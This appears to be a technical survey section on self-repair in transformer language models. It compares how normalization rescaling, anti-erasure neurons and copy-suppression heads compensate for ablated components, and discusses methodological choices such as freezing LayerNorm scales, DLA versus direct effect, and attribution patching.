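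Repairing 30 percent of a head's DLA differs from accounting for 30 percent of its self-repair whenever repair is incomplete. If a head has a DLA of 1.0, total self-repair is 0.6 and normalization supplies 0.3, then normalization has repaired 30 percent of the DLA but accounts for half of the self-repair. The 30 percent figure comes from an appendix plot of the normalization term as a percentage of DLA, and no corresponding measurement supports 30 percent as a share of self-repair.

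For each selected token, Rushing and Nanda divided the normalization term by the head's clean DLA. They clipped the results, setting negative values to 0 and values above 100 percent to 100 percent, and then averaged them. In most of the six models, the averages for many layers were around 30 percent.

They clipped the results because the raw percentages were useless. For a last-layer head under zero ablation, the formula gives

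$$\frac{\text{normalization term}}{\mathrm{DLA}}=(g-1)\left(\frac{\ell}{\mathrm{DLA}}-1\right)$$

The amount of repair hardly shrinks as the head's DLA approaches zero, so the ratio of repair to DLA becomes very large. The table shows this for a clean logit of 12 and a scale ratio of 1.02.

| Head's DLA | Normalization term, in logits | As a share of DLA | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 10% | 10% |
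| 1 | 0.220 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.238 | 238% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.240 | 2,398% | 100% |
| −0.1 | 0.242 | −242% | 0% |

A token with a DLA of 0.0001 would have a share of about 240,000 percent and would by itself raise the average over a thousand tokens by 240 percentage points. A tiny negative DLA would lower it just as much. When Rushing and Nanda averaged over all tokens without clipping, they needed an axis from −15,000 to 15,000 percent to plot the results. If a head's DLA varies continuously through zero and is near zero as often as it is for most heads, the average size of 1/DLA is infinite, and the measured average does not converge however many tokens are included.

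Selecting the tokens with the highest DLA removes most of the near-zero denominators, but the percentage then describes only those tokens. They tend to have large correct logits and heads that agree with the rest of the stream, which both increase the normalization term. They also have the largest denominators, which reduces the share. The stronger effect will vary from head to head, so the share on these tokens could be higher or lower than on other text.

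Clipping negative shares to zero hides the cases in which normalization made the loss worse, so the average can't be negative and will usually be positive even if the effects cancel out. If the true share were 30 percent on half of the tokens and −30 percent on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the clipped average would be 15 percent. Capping shares at 100 percent lowers the average instead, because it leaves out any repair beyond the DLA.

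Rushing and Nanda offer another possible reading of their number, that the repair from normalization is larger than the head's DLA in 30 percent of cases. This would be exactly right only if the clipped share were zero on the other 70 percent of tokens. Each token at the 100 percent cap adds its full weight to the average, so an average of 30 percent means that at most 30 percent of tokens are at the cap. If normalization repaired exactly 30 percent of the DLA on every token, the average would be the same and no token would reach the cap. Many distributions between these two extremes would also give an average of 30 percent.

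They acknowledge most of these difficulties. They call the 30 percent figure "directional", meaning it shows that the effect exists without measuring it precisely, and they plot individual heads because the heads within a layer differ so much. The figure is good evidence that normalization often repairs a noticeable fraction of what a late head contributes, but it doesn't justify subtracting 30 percent from another measurement of self-repair to correct for normalization. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use other models and another method, and attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked to normalization.

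### Anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda found another cause of self-repair in the MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues had seen late MLP layers partly cancel what earlier layers wrote, which they called erasure. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and traced much of it to small numbers of neurons. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10 percent of the DLA of head L30H8 in over 40 percent of the cases they selected. The most helpful neurons vary with the text. When they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the selected tokens. These few neurons also don't account for the layer's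 whole response, since roughly 40 percent of its neurons changed their contributions a little, and many of the changes cancelled out. Attention heads can act in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in the IOI task to two copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues argue that components of this kind already oppose the earlier signal in the clean run, so ablation removes that opposition rather than switching on a backup.

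### A side effect of ablation

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but the normalization results made them doubt it. They describe this part of self-repair as a mathematical side effect of an ablation changing the length of the residual stream. The experiments on the last layer of Pythia-160M support this view, since the logit recovers there even though no other component's output changes.

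The scale also contains no information about what the ablation removed. Suppose that after an ablation the surviving contributions give the correct token a logit of 8 and a wrong token a logit of 9. A scale ratio of 1.02 raises them to 8.16 and 9.18. If we measure only the correct token, this counts as 0.16 logits of self-repair, but the wrong token's lead has grown from 1 to 1.02, so the model is slightly more confident in its mistake. A backup head that found the right name again would reverse the order of the two tokens, which rescaling can't do at any ratio.

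Rushing and Nanda connect this to a wider problem with ablation. Replacing one output may put the model in an internal state that no real text would produce and that training did not prepare it to handle. They suspect that other instances of self-repair are also uninteresting consequences of such states, and they suggest keeping interventions closer to normal runs, for instance by freezing the scale or avoiding zero ablation. But they do not claim that this explains all self-repair. Their analysis covers only effects on the logits, and they say it is unclear whether the same mechanisms would explain repair in other measures of what a head does.

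Self-repair may do only limited harm when researchers just want to find the circuit for a task, the small set of components that carries it out. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large error in measuring their importance need not change which ones are selected. Selection is less reliable for borderline components, because the amount of self-repair differs between heads and can move one across the researcher's chosen threshold. The normalization term is a particular problem here because it distorts the weaker heads most, relative to their DLA.

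Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, for the self-repair that normalization does not explain. Under this hypothesis, the stream holds a draft of the answer, and many layers act to reduce its remaining error. If an early head fails to do a task, a later one does it instead. As evidence, they took the output of a head in GPT-2 medium, L21H1, and added it to the stream that the head itself reads. The head's DLA fell, and it fell further when they multiplied the added output by 3 or 5, which is consistent with a head doing less when its contribution is already in the stream.

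Normalization may also explain part of this result. Adding a large vector will usually lengthen the stream, which raises the scale before the attention layer and shrinks everything else the head reads. That can't be the whole explanation, because some other heads increased their DLA under the same treatment. Rushing and Nanda also mention, as evidence against the hypothesis itself, that induction heads, which continue patterns that have already appeared in the text, do not seem to be repaired when they are ablated.

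## Separating rescaling from compensation by other components

Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent figure is for single heads on ordinary text, where nobody knows in advance which later components will respond. The IOI task is easier to analyze because researchers have already identified many of the heads involved. Three 2026 studies, two of them mainly on this task, try to separate rescaling from real compensation. Each uses a different method, and their figures are hard to compare with one another or with the 30 percent.

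### Copy suppression

On the IOI task, much of the compensation comes from heads that normally lower the right answer's logit. *Copy Suppression* traces this to L10H7, a head in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" again. L10H7 suppresses that prediction, which makes "war" more likely. *Copy Suppression* tests this account by deleting everything the head does except this behaviour. On web text, this preserved 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the predicted probabilities.

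Suppression usually keeps the model from copying tokens wrongly. In the IOI task, however, the copied name is the right answer, so L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary". Ablating the Name Mover Heads makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 suppresses it less and the logit partly recovers. Backup heads instead raise the name's logit, and they attend to the name more when the Name Movers stop copying it.

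L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, account for 39 percent of self-repair. This figure is their share of the summed changes in components downstream of the Name Movers, and that sum has no term for normalization.

Ahmad and colleagues found that L10H7 responds gradually to changes in the Name Movers' outputs. They moved the outputs of two Name Movers step by step from their clean values toward their values on the same sentence with the names swapped. Of the ten later heads they tested, seven responded roughly linearly, all in opposition to the Name Movers, and L10H7's slope was about seven times as steep as the next steepest. This supports their argument that such heads oppose the signal all along.

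### Splitting the repair into parts

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues split the repair into contributions from copy-suppression release and the responses of other components, and attributed the remainder to the final normalization. They set the outputs of selected heads to zero at every position and measured all contributions to the logit difference using the normalization scale from the clean run. They chose the copy-suppression heads mainly by their weights, so the choice did not depend on how the heads responded to the ablation.

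In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads subtract 0.41 logits in the clean run, about 9 percent of the logit difference. Ablating ten retrieval heads removed about three quarters of this suppression, which accounted for a third of the total repair. Normalization accounted for 14 percent of the repair. Reduced suppression can restore at most the 0.41 logits that the heads originally subtracted. With twenty or more heads ablated, the other components contributed at least twice as much as reduced suppression did. The normalization term never exceeded 0.21 logits, regardless of how many heads were ablated.

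They then compared six Pythia models. They adjusted the ablation in each model on 1,000 prompts until it removed a similar amount of DLA, then applied it unchanged to 2,000 new prompts. The table gives the results in logits, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

| Pythia model | DLA removed | Copy-suppression release | Other components | Normalization | Total repair | Normalization's share of repair |
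|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | 0.864 | 14% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | 1.021 | 4% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | 0.783 | 4% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.412 | 16% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.268 | 3% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.269 | 18% |

In the three smallest models, total repair exceeds the DLA removed, so removing the heads slightly increased the logit difference in favour of the right name. Normalization's share of the repair shows no trend with size. It is highest in the 12B model, where the normalization term is less than half as large in logits as in the 410M model, but the rest of the repair has shrunk even more. Both models have a clean logit difference of about 4.3, so their normalization terms correspond to average scale ratios of roughly 1.03 at 410M and 1.01 at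 12B.

The share also depends on how much the other responses cancel out, because the "other components" column is a net sum of helpful and harmful responses. To measure the helpful heads' effect, Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive ones at their clean outputs during the ablation. This caused a further drop of 0.30 logits in the 12B model, although the net response of the attention heads was only 0.07. In the 2.8B model the further drop was 0.84, about twice the total repair. Some of this extra loss comes from downstream components reacting to the held heads, so it does not measure the heads' own contributions exactly. Still, the 16 percent share of the net repair at 2.8B could be a much smaller share of all the compensation.

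Gupta and colleagues also ran the decomposition on Llama 3.1 8B, which uses RMSNorm, but they plot the result without giving a value for the normalization term.

### Repeating the ablation with the clean scales

Gupta and colleagues isolate only the final normalization in their accounting. An experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the rescaling at all 25 normalization layers of GPT-2 small at once.

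The experiment is part of a method for finding backup heads. These heads do little in the intact model, so ablating them one at a time does not reveal them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three Name Movers, and ranks the heads by how much their effect has grown. If $z$ stands for the logits, $M$ for the Name Movers and $u$ for the candidate, the score is

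$$\text{growth}(u)=\mathcal{E}\big(z_{M\text{ removed}}-z_{M\text{ and }u\text{ removed}}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_{\text{clean}}-z_{u\text{ removed}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its clean probability. A change that moves all logits equally has no variance and therefore counts as zero.

Rescaling can increase a head's measured effect even if the head does not compensate. Suppose removing the Name Movers raises the final scale ratio to 1.02. A last-layer head whose output is unchanged then moves the logits by about 2 percent more. Because the score squares these changes, the head's measured effect grows by about 4 percent.

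To remove this influence, the experiment records the divisor at every LayerNorm in the clean run and reuses it in the ablated runs. Reusing the recorded divisors with nothing ablated reproduced the original logits to within 0.001, so the reuse itself introduces almost no error.

The measure of success is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The eight known backups and 133 other candidates form 1,064 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.941 with normalization left on means the method misorders about 63 of them. Holding the scales fixed raises AUC to 0.983, or about 18 misordered pairs. Also fixing the mean that LayerNorm subtracts gives 0.978.

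The improvement comes from a drop in the growth scores of the non-backup heads. Fixing the scales lowered their average from −0.001 to −0.030. The backups' average fell from 0.076 to 0.062, so they kept 81 percent of their growth, and the gap between the two groups widened from 0.077 to 0.092. With normalization left on, rescaling had apparently offset a real decline in the non-backup heads' effects. One likely reason for the decline is that some of these heads influence the answer through the Name Movers and lose that route when the Name Movers are removed.

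The experiment establishes that rescaling did not create the backups' response, but not that normalization causes the remaining 19 percent of self-repair. The score measures squared changes across the whole vocabulary, not logits recovered, and the experiment fixes every normalization layer instead of only the last.

The same work also gives an accounting in logits, but it divides each run's contributions by that run's own final scale, so they already include the rescaling and there is no separate normalization term. Removing the Name Movers took away 2.52 logits of direct contribution, yet the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39. The other heads include L10H7 and L11H10, so weaker copy suppression probably accounts for part of their change. If the scale ratio were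 1.02, about 0.03 of the backups' 1.68 would come from rescaling. This accounting differs from Gupta and colleagues' only in the choice of divisor, but an analyst who compared the two could easily conclude that normalization matters in one model and not in the other.

Two further results support real compensation by the backups. When the experimenters removed the Name Movers and held the backups at their clean outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57. When they faded the Name Movers out in four equal steps, the backups' outputs were 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0 percent longer. This nearly linear growth fits Ahmad and colleagues' view that the heads respond in proportion to how much is removed, rather than switching on.

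But part of the lengthening may not be specific to backups. In a separate comparison, the outputs of five weak name-copying heads were about 16 percent longer after the removal, and those of heads from the same layers with similar effects in the intact model were 9 percent longer. Rescaled inputs could explain some of this general increase, but some of the comparison heads could also be undocumented backups.

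The results above all use zero ablation, and the choice of ablation also matters. When the experimenters replaced outputs with their averages and left normalization on, the AUC was 0.974, which recovers most of the improvement from fixing the scales. This suggests that much of the interference came from the way zero ablation changes the norm of the residual stream, but replacing outputs with averages changes other things as well.

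### Testing whether rescaling could be the whole explanation

Ahmad and colleagues calculated how large a component's response should be if rescaling were its only cause. In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. In each model, they identified one or two "core" neurons responsible for more than half of the effect on the model's answer. They then moved the core's activation toward its value on a matched statement with the opposite truth value and measured how the contributions of later neurons changed.

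A change in the final scale alone multiplies every contribution to the verdict by the scale ratio $g$. A neuron that contributed $E_0$ in the clean run should then contribute $gE_0$, a change of $(g-1)E_0$. Because $g$ is always positive, rescaling can strengthen or weaken a contribution but never reverse its sign.

They checked this prediction on one neuron each in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which all use RMSNorm, with 50 pairs of statements per model. They did not check it on Mistral-7B, the fourth model in their main experiments. In all three models tested, the neuron went from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it under a strong enough intervention, which rescaling alone can't cause. Gemma's neuron, for example, went from −1.42 to +1.22 logits on true statements.

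The 4.5 percent maximum comes from the Qwen neuron on true statements. Its clean contribution was −2.86. At the strongest intervention, four times the ordinary swap, the scale ratio was 0.890, so rescaling alone predicts a change of (0.890 − 1) × (−2.86), or about +0.315. The observed change was +6.94, so rescaling accounts for 4.5 percent of it. In six of the twelve comparisons that Ahmad and colleagues tabulate, rescaling predicts a change in the wrong direction. At the ordinary swap, it never explains more than 0.6 percent of the observed change.

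However, rescaling's share of the change can exceed 4.5 percent if the change is divided up differently. The calculation above multiplies the neuron's clean contribution by the scale ratio, but the model's final normalization multiplies the neuron's contribution after the intervention. Llama's neuron went from −0.04 to +0.17 on true statements, at a scale ratio of 1.157. With the clean scale, the new contribution would have been about 0.147, so rescaling added about 0.023 of the total change of 0.21, or 11 percent. For the Qwen neuron, the same correction has the opposite sign, because rescaling reduced its new contribution from about 4.6 to 4.1. The sign reversals remain in both calculations and are stronger evidence than the percentage that rescaling is not the main cause.

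The result also depends on the intervention. Zero ablation removes an output, which usually shortens the stream. A swap replaces the output with an opposing one, which at four times the ordinary strength can add more length than the original did. When it does, the stream grows and the scale ratio falls below 1, as happened with Qwen. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and say their limit does not apply to experiments that delete a component.

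### Why the estimates differ

The published percentages answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Work | Intervention | Quantity measured | What the percentage means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | One head, resample ablation | Correct token's logit on selected tokens | Normalization term as a share of the head's DLA, clipped and averaged over tokens | Around 30% in many layers |
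| Gupta and colleagues | Sets of heads, zero ablation | Logit difference on IOI prompts | Normalization term as a share of total repair | 14% in GPT-2 XL with ten heads ablated, 3–18% in Pythia |
| Ahmad and colleagues | One or two neurons, graded swap | One later neuron's contribution to a true/false verdict | Change predicted from rescaling as a share of the observed change | At most 4.5% |

The denominators differ, but this does not explain the gap. If we divide the Pythia normalization terms by the DLA removed, as Rushing and Nanda do, the 12B model's 18 percent becomes 6 percent and the 410M model's 14 percent becomes 15 percent. The ranking of the models changes, but all six fall between 1 and 15 percent, still well below 30 percent.

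Different averaging methods may explain some of the difference. Rushing and Nanda calculate a percentage for each token and average the percentages, while the Pythia shares are one average divided by another. Suppose normalization restores 0.2 logits on each of two tokens, where the head's DLA is 2 and 0.25. The shares are 10 and 80 percent, which average 45 percent, but dividing the average repair by the average DLA gives 18 percent. Averaging percentages gives more weight to tokens with a small DLA, although clipping and the selection of high-DLA tokens limit this in Rushing and Nanda's data. Nobody has recalculated their figure as a ratio of averages, so the size of the effect is unknown.

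Measuring a logit difference instead of a single logit should lower the estimate further. This follows from the formula for the normalization term whenever the surviving logit is larger than the surviving difference. The reduction could explain most of the gap between 30 percent and the Pythia results, but confirming this would require measuring both quantities on the same ablations.

The type of ablation can't explain why Gupta and colleagues' estimates are lower than Rushing and Nanda's. Zero ablation usually lowers the scale more than resample ablation does, as Rushing and Nanda's measurements on L11H2 show, so it should have made the normalization term larger. For Ahmad and colleagues' swaps, the measured scale ratios show directly that the swaps often didn't amplify anything.

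Ablating more heads at once can lower the scale further, but it also reduces the logit difference left for the rescaling to amplify. This fits the results in GPT-2 XL, where the normalization term rises and then falls. Backup heads that restore some of the stream's length may contribute to the fall, but Gupta and colleagues do not report the scales needed to test this.

The choice of text could matter in either direction. Rushing and Nanda kept the tokens on which a head most strongly supports the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues used IOI prompts, on at least 99 percent of which the Pythia models prefer the right name, and ablated the retrieval heads with the highest DLA first. Both experiments therefore select for agreement between components, but it is unclear which does so more strongly without a test on the same model.

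The type of normalization is an unlikely explanation, because the same scale ratio has the same effect in LayerNorm and RMSNorm. But the percentages from models with RMSNorm all come from swapping individual neurons, not from ablating attention heads, so we can't conclude from Ahmad and colleagues' low figure that rescaling matters less in large models with RMSNorm.

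## Holding the scale fixed when ablating and attributing

These estimates disagree partly because the teams made different choices about what to put in place of the removed output and which run's scale to divide by. Anyone who wants to isolate one component's contribution has to make the same choices, and none of the options is neutral. If normalization runs as usual, the ablation also rescales every surviving component, but fixing the scale puts the model in a state that it never reaches on its own.

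### What to put in place of the output

The common ablations all remove a head's output $h$ and differ in what they add back. Let $q$ be the rest of the stream, so that the clean stream is $q+h$ and its squared length is $|q|^2+2\,h\cdot q+|h|^2$. Let $m$ be the head's average output over the reference texts, and $V$ the total variance of its output around that average. If the substitute has nothing to do with the current text, the squared length after the ablation is

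$$\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}&\quad |q|^2\\
\text{mean:}&\quad |q|^2+2\,m\cdot q+|m|^2\\
\text{resample, on average:}&\quad |q|^2+2\,m\cdot q+|m|^2+V
\end{aligned}$$

When a head's output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, zero ablation usually moves the normalization scale further from its clean value than other ablation methods do, because it removes that output without replacing it.

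There are exceptions. A head that writes very little on most texts has a small $m$ and a small $V$, so all three ablations have nearly the same effect. This could be why Rushing and Nanda saw similar scale ratios under all three for one last-layer head of GPT-2 small. If a head's average output opposes the rest of the stream strongly enough, mean ablation shortens the stream more than zero ablation does. If a head was cancelling part of the stream, zero ablation leaves the stream too long and resampling usually makes it longer still, so zero ablation may well disturb the norm least.

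The choice of substitute for a head's output can greatly change how heads rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tried four substitutes in its search for the backup heads of GPT-2 small: zero, the head's mean output, a resampled output, and random noise with the same mean and spread as the head's real outputs. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.603 with zeros, 0.753 with means, 0.691 with resampled outputs and 0.699 with noise. The AUC of the paper's own score, which compares two ablations of the same head, stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. The paper drew each random substitute once per head and reused it in both ablations. With a fresh draw each time, chance differences between the substitutes would have looked like a change in the head's importance.

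Normalization probably explains only part of these differences, since the substitutes differ in content as well as length. None of them keeps the scale at its clean value on every token, so the analyst must freeze the scale to hold it there.

### Recording and replaying the scales

The procedure takes one extra run to record the scales and another to check them:

```
clean run:    at every normalization layer and position,
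              save the scale

check run:    change nothing, but divide by the saved scales;
              the logits should match the clean run

ablated run:  replace the component's output;
              divide by the saved scales at the chosen layers
```

The saved values must come from the same layer, position and text as the values they replace. An average for each layer would not work, because in the GPT-2 models the residual stream at the first position is close to ten times as long as elsewhere. TransformerLens, an interpretability library by Neel Nanda, exposes each divisor as `hook_scale`, so an analyst can save and replace it without changing the model's code.

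The check run detects scales saved at the wrong layer or position, but not a freeze that never took effect, because an intact run with ordinary normalization also reproduces its own logits. Zero-ablating the last MLP layer with the final scale frozen tests for this. Only the final normalization reads that layer's output, so the ablation must lower each logit by exactly the layer's DLA, apart from rounding. If any self-repair remains, the model is still recomputing the scale.

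LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* tried freezing that as well, but there is little reason to do so. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the mean of one component's output changes only that component's contribution. Freezing the mean also adds an error. Ordinarily, the layer removes the all-ones part of whatever the ablation changed. With the clean mean frozen, removing an output whose entries average $\mu_h$ leaves an extra $-\mu_h/S$ in every entry of the normalized vector. The next weight matrix then receives an input along the all-ones direction, which never happens in an ordinary run. This is consistent with the paper's finding that backup heads were separated less well when the mean was frozen too, although the gap was small. The choice makes no difference if every component's output already has mean zero, and it does not arise in RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract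 a mean.

### Which scales to freeze

Suppose a head has a DLA of 1.0 on a token with a clean logit of 12, so DLA alone predicts 11.0 after zero ablation. The analyst runs the same ablation three times, with invented but typical results:

| Scales frozen | Logit after ablation | What can still change it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | The missing output, all rescaling, all responses by later components |
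| Final only | 11.3 | The missing output, rescaling at earlier layers, all responses |
| Every one | 11.2 | The missing output and later components' responses to it |

Total self-repair is 0.5. The final normalization supplies 0.2 of it, the earlier normalization layers 0.1, and the response of later components to the missing output 0.2. A DLA-based accounting would have found the 0.2 from the final normalization but combined the remaining 0.3 into one figure. The split depends a little on the order of freezing, because the final scale depends on what the later components write, which changes slightly once the earlier scales are frozen.

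Which scales to freeze depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst who plans to delete a head to make a model smaller should let every scale be recomputed, because the smaller model will normalize whatever remains. To test whether later heads compensate, the analyst should freeze at least the final scale, or the model's growing confidence will be mistaken for compensation. Freezing every scale isolates how later components react to the missing information by removing the effect of changes in the size of everything else they read.

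Suppose an analyst zero-ablates a head and holds the outputs of all later components at their clean values. The logit then falls by the head's direct effect (DE) if the final normalization scale is recomputed, and by its direct logit attribution (DLA) if the scale is frozen.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest path patching to keep an intervention close to normal runs. This method treats the model as a graph with an edge between each pair of components in different layers, and sends the changed output along chosen edges only. This limits which components receive the change, but each of them still normalizes its input. An analyst who patches only the path from a head to the logits must still decide whether to hold the final scale fixed.

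### What a frozen run costs

Freezing the scale has its own drawback, because it combines activations from one run with scales from another. An ordinary normalized vector always has length $\sqrt d$ after the division and before the learned weights are applied. In a frozen run the length is $\sqrt d\,S'/S = \sqrt d/g$, which no input text can produce unless $g = 1$.

With a scale ratio of 1.02, the vectors in GPT-2 small are about 27.2 long instead of 27.7, and the later components will probably treat them much as usual. But if an ablation halves the length of the stream in an early layer, a frozen run sends the next attention layer a vector of half the normal length. Leaving biases aside, that layer's queries and keys are then also half as long, so its attention scores fall to a quarter of their normal size and its heads attend much more evenly than they would on any real text. An ordinary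 run would instead double the surviving contributions, which is just as artificial. The scale ratios are therefore worth reporting along with the result. The two kinds of run give the later components almost the same input if all the ratios are near 1, but neither reliably shows the ablated component's normal role if some are far from 1.

Freezing the scale can also remove an effect that the model uses. A confidence neuron works mainly by changing the final scale, so it does almost nothing when that scale is frozen. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), considers it principled to treat the scales as constants if the model does not use normalization to compute anything, and "pretty broken if it does".

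### How far DLA is from the direct effect

Treating the scale as a constant is also the most common way to handle normalization when attributing a result to components without ablating them. DLA does this at the final layer. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, taken from a filtered version of The Pile. For the correct next token at each position, they compared each head's DLA with its DE and calculated

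$$\text{error}=\frac{\text{average of }|\mathrm{DLA}-\mathrm{DE}|}{\text{average of }|\mathrm{DE}|}$$

They divided one average by another instead of averaging per-token ratios, which avoids the near-zero denominators that Rushing and Nanda ran into. They repeated the measurement on their LN-free model and on a copy of GPT-2 small that they had fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

| Model | Error | 95% confidence interval |
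|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 small | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| Fine-tuned, LN-free | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

The intervals for the two models with LayerNorm overlap so much that the increase after ordinary fine-tuning may be chance. The zero, on the other hand, was certain in advance. An LN-free model divides by a constant $\bar S$ whatever the stream contains, so for any output $c$ with its mean removed,

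$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=\frac{u\cdot r}{\bar S}-\frac{u\cdot(r-c)}{\bar S}=\frac{u\cdot c}{\bar S}=\mathrm{DLA}(c)$$

The measurement on the LN-free model is a useful check on the code, but it doesn't show that DLA predicts the full effect of an ablation there, because later attention and MLP layers can still respond to the missing output.

The measured 49 percent error is compatible with small errors for the few heads that an analyst would pick out, though the average alone can't establish that. The gap between DLA and DE, $(g-1)(\ell-\mathrm{DLA})$, is about as large for a weak head as for a strong one with the same scale ratio. With a clean logit of 12 and a ratio of 1.005, a head with a DLA of 1.0 has a DE of about 0.945, an error of 6 percent. A head with a DLA of 0.1 has a DE of about 0.04, and the error is larger than the DE itself. For a group of nine such weak heads and one strong one,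 Baroni and colleagues' formula gives an error of 45 percent. The measured figure also depends on how the logits are centered.

DE values do not add up to the logit, so DE is not simply a corrected version of DLA. When every component is small compared with the stream, the DE values add up to roughly zero, for the same reason that gradient times output does. DLA shows how the components make up a logit, while DE measures how much the logit would change if an output were removed just before the final normalization. It is a mistake to report DLA values as predictions of the effect of removal.

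### Attribution patching

Gradients raise the same problem at every normalization layer. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a fast substitute for activation patching. Activation patching means taking an activation from a run on one prompt and inserting it into a run on another. In one of Nanda's examples, the source prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the recipient prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave". If inserting one head's output moves the recipient's answer from "John" toward "Mary", that output carries information about which name to choose.

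Activation patching needs a new run for every activation tested. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once from a run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. For an activation $a$ and a measure $M$, such as the logit difference,

$$\Delta M\approx\nabla_a M\cdot(a_{\text{source}}-a_{\text{recipient}})$$

with the gradient taken in the recipient run. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster for testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

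The estimate is accurate only if the measure changes almost linearly between the two activations. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that it worked well for the outputs of single heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for most whole layers. It worked badly for the first MLP layer and for the entire residual stream. Nanda had expected it to be almost perfect for the stream near the last layer, since little follows except a matrix multiplication, and blamed normalization for the failure. The gradient does not capture the part of a change that lies along the stream. This part is usually small for a single head's output but can be large when the whole stream is replaced.

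At the final normalization, the error has a simple form. Let $\ell_s$ and $\ell_r$ be the logit differences in the source and recipient runs, $\theta$ the angle between the two final streams, and $k$ the source stream's length divided by the recipient's. Leaving LayerNorm's bias aside, replacing the final stream gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{true change:}&\quad \ell_s-\ell_r\\
\text{ordinary gradient:}&\quad k(\ell_s-\cos\theta\;\ell_r)\\
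\text{gradient with constant scale:}&\quad k\,\ell_s-\ell_r
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the logit difference goes from −3 to 3, and the two streams have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8. The true change is 6 and the ordinary gradient gives 5.4. If the analyst instead measures a single logit, which rises from 12 to 15, the true change is 3 but the gradient still gives 5.4, an error of 80 percent. Logit differences are therefore safer here too.

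To fix this, Nanda suggests treating the scales as constants in the backward pass. In the example, this gives the right answer for both measures. But if the source stream were 10 percent longer, the constant-scale gradient would give 6.3 for the logit difference, while the ordinary gradient would give 5.94, which happens to be closer to 6. The constant-scale gradient estimates the result of a different experiment, activation patching with the recipient's scale frozen, and at the final layer it matches that result exactly. An analyst who tests such estimates against ordinary activation patching will count the difference between the two experiments as an error.

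Baroni and colleagues used their LN-free model to test whether normalization is the main obstacle. They wrote 480 IOI prompts with different names, places and objects, and paired each with counterparts that covered every order of the names. All prompts had the same length, with the names in the same positions. They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on the residual stream before each block, in the original, fine-tuned and LN-free versions of GPT-2 small. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all positions in the fine-tuned model and subtracted the same sum for the LN-free model, so a positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had helped.

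It had not. The average over the layers was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), so the LN-free model was very slightly worse, by much less than the layers differed from one another. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear operations. The candidates Nanda lists are the softmax that produces attention weights, the multiplication of those weights by the values, the activation function of the MLP neurons, and the final softmax, which does not affect a logit difference. For instance, a saturated attention weight can have a gradient near zero even though a large patch would change it completely.

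This is good evidence that normalization isn't the main source of error for stream patches on this task, but it doesn't refute the formula above. Baroni and colleagues patched the stream before each block, so every patch still passed through at least one attention layer and one MLP layer, whose errors may have been much larger. Two IOI prompts that differ in one name probably have similar final streams, which would keep the error from the final normalization small. Because the study compared two separately fine-tuned models, the result doesn't show how constant scales would affect gradients in the original GPT-2.

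Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two other kinds of failure in the method that make important activations look unimportant, and designed a corrected version, AtP\*, to fix both. One correction deals with saturated attention. The other, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass with the gradient through one layer blocked at a time, so that opposite effects along different routes are less likely to cancel out. *Conditional Co-Ablation* groups GradDrop with *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* as methods that correct for distortions from self-repair.

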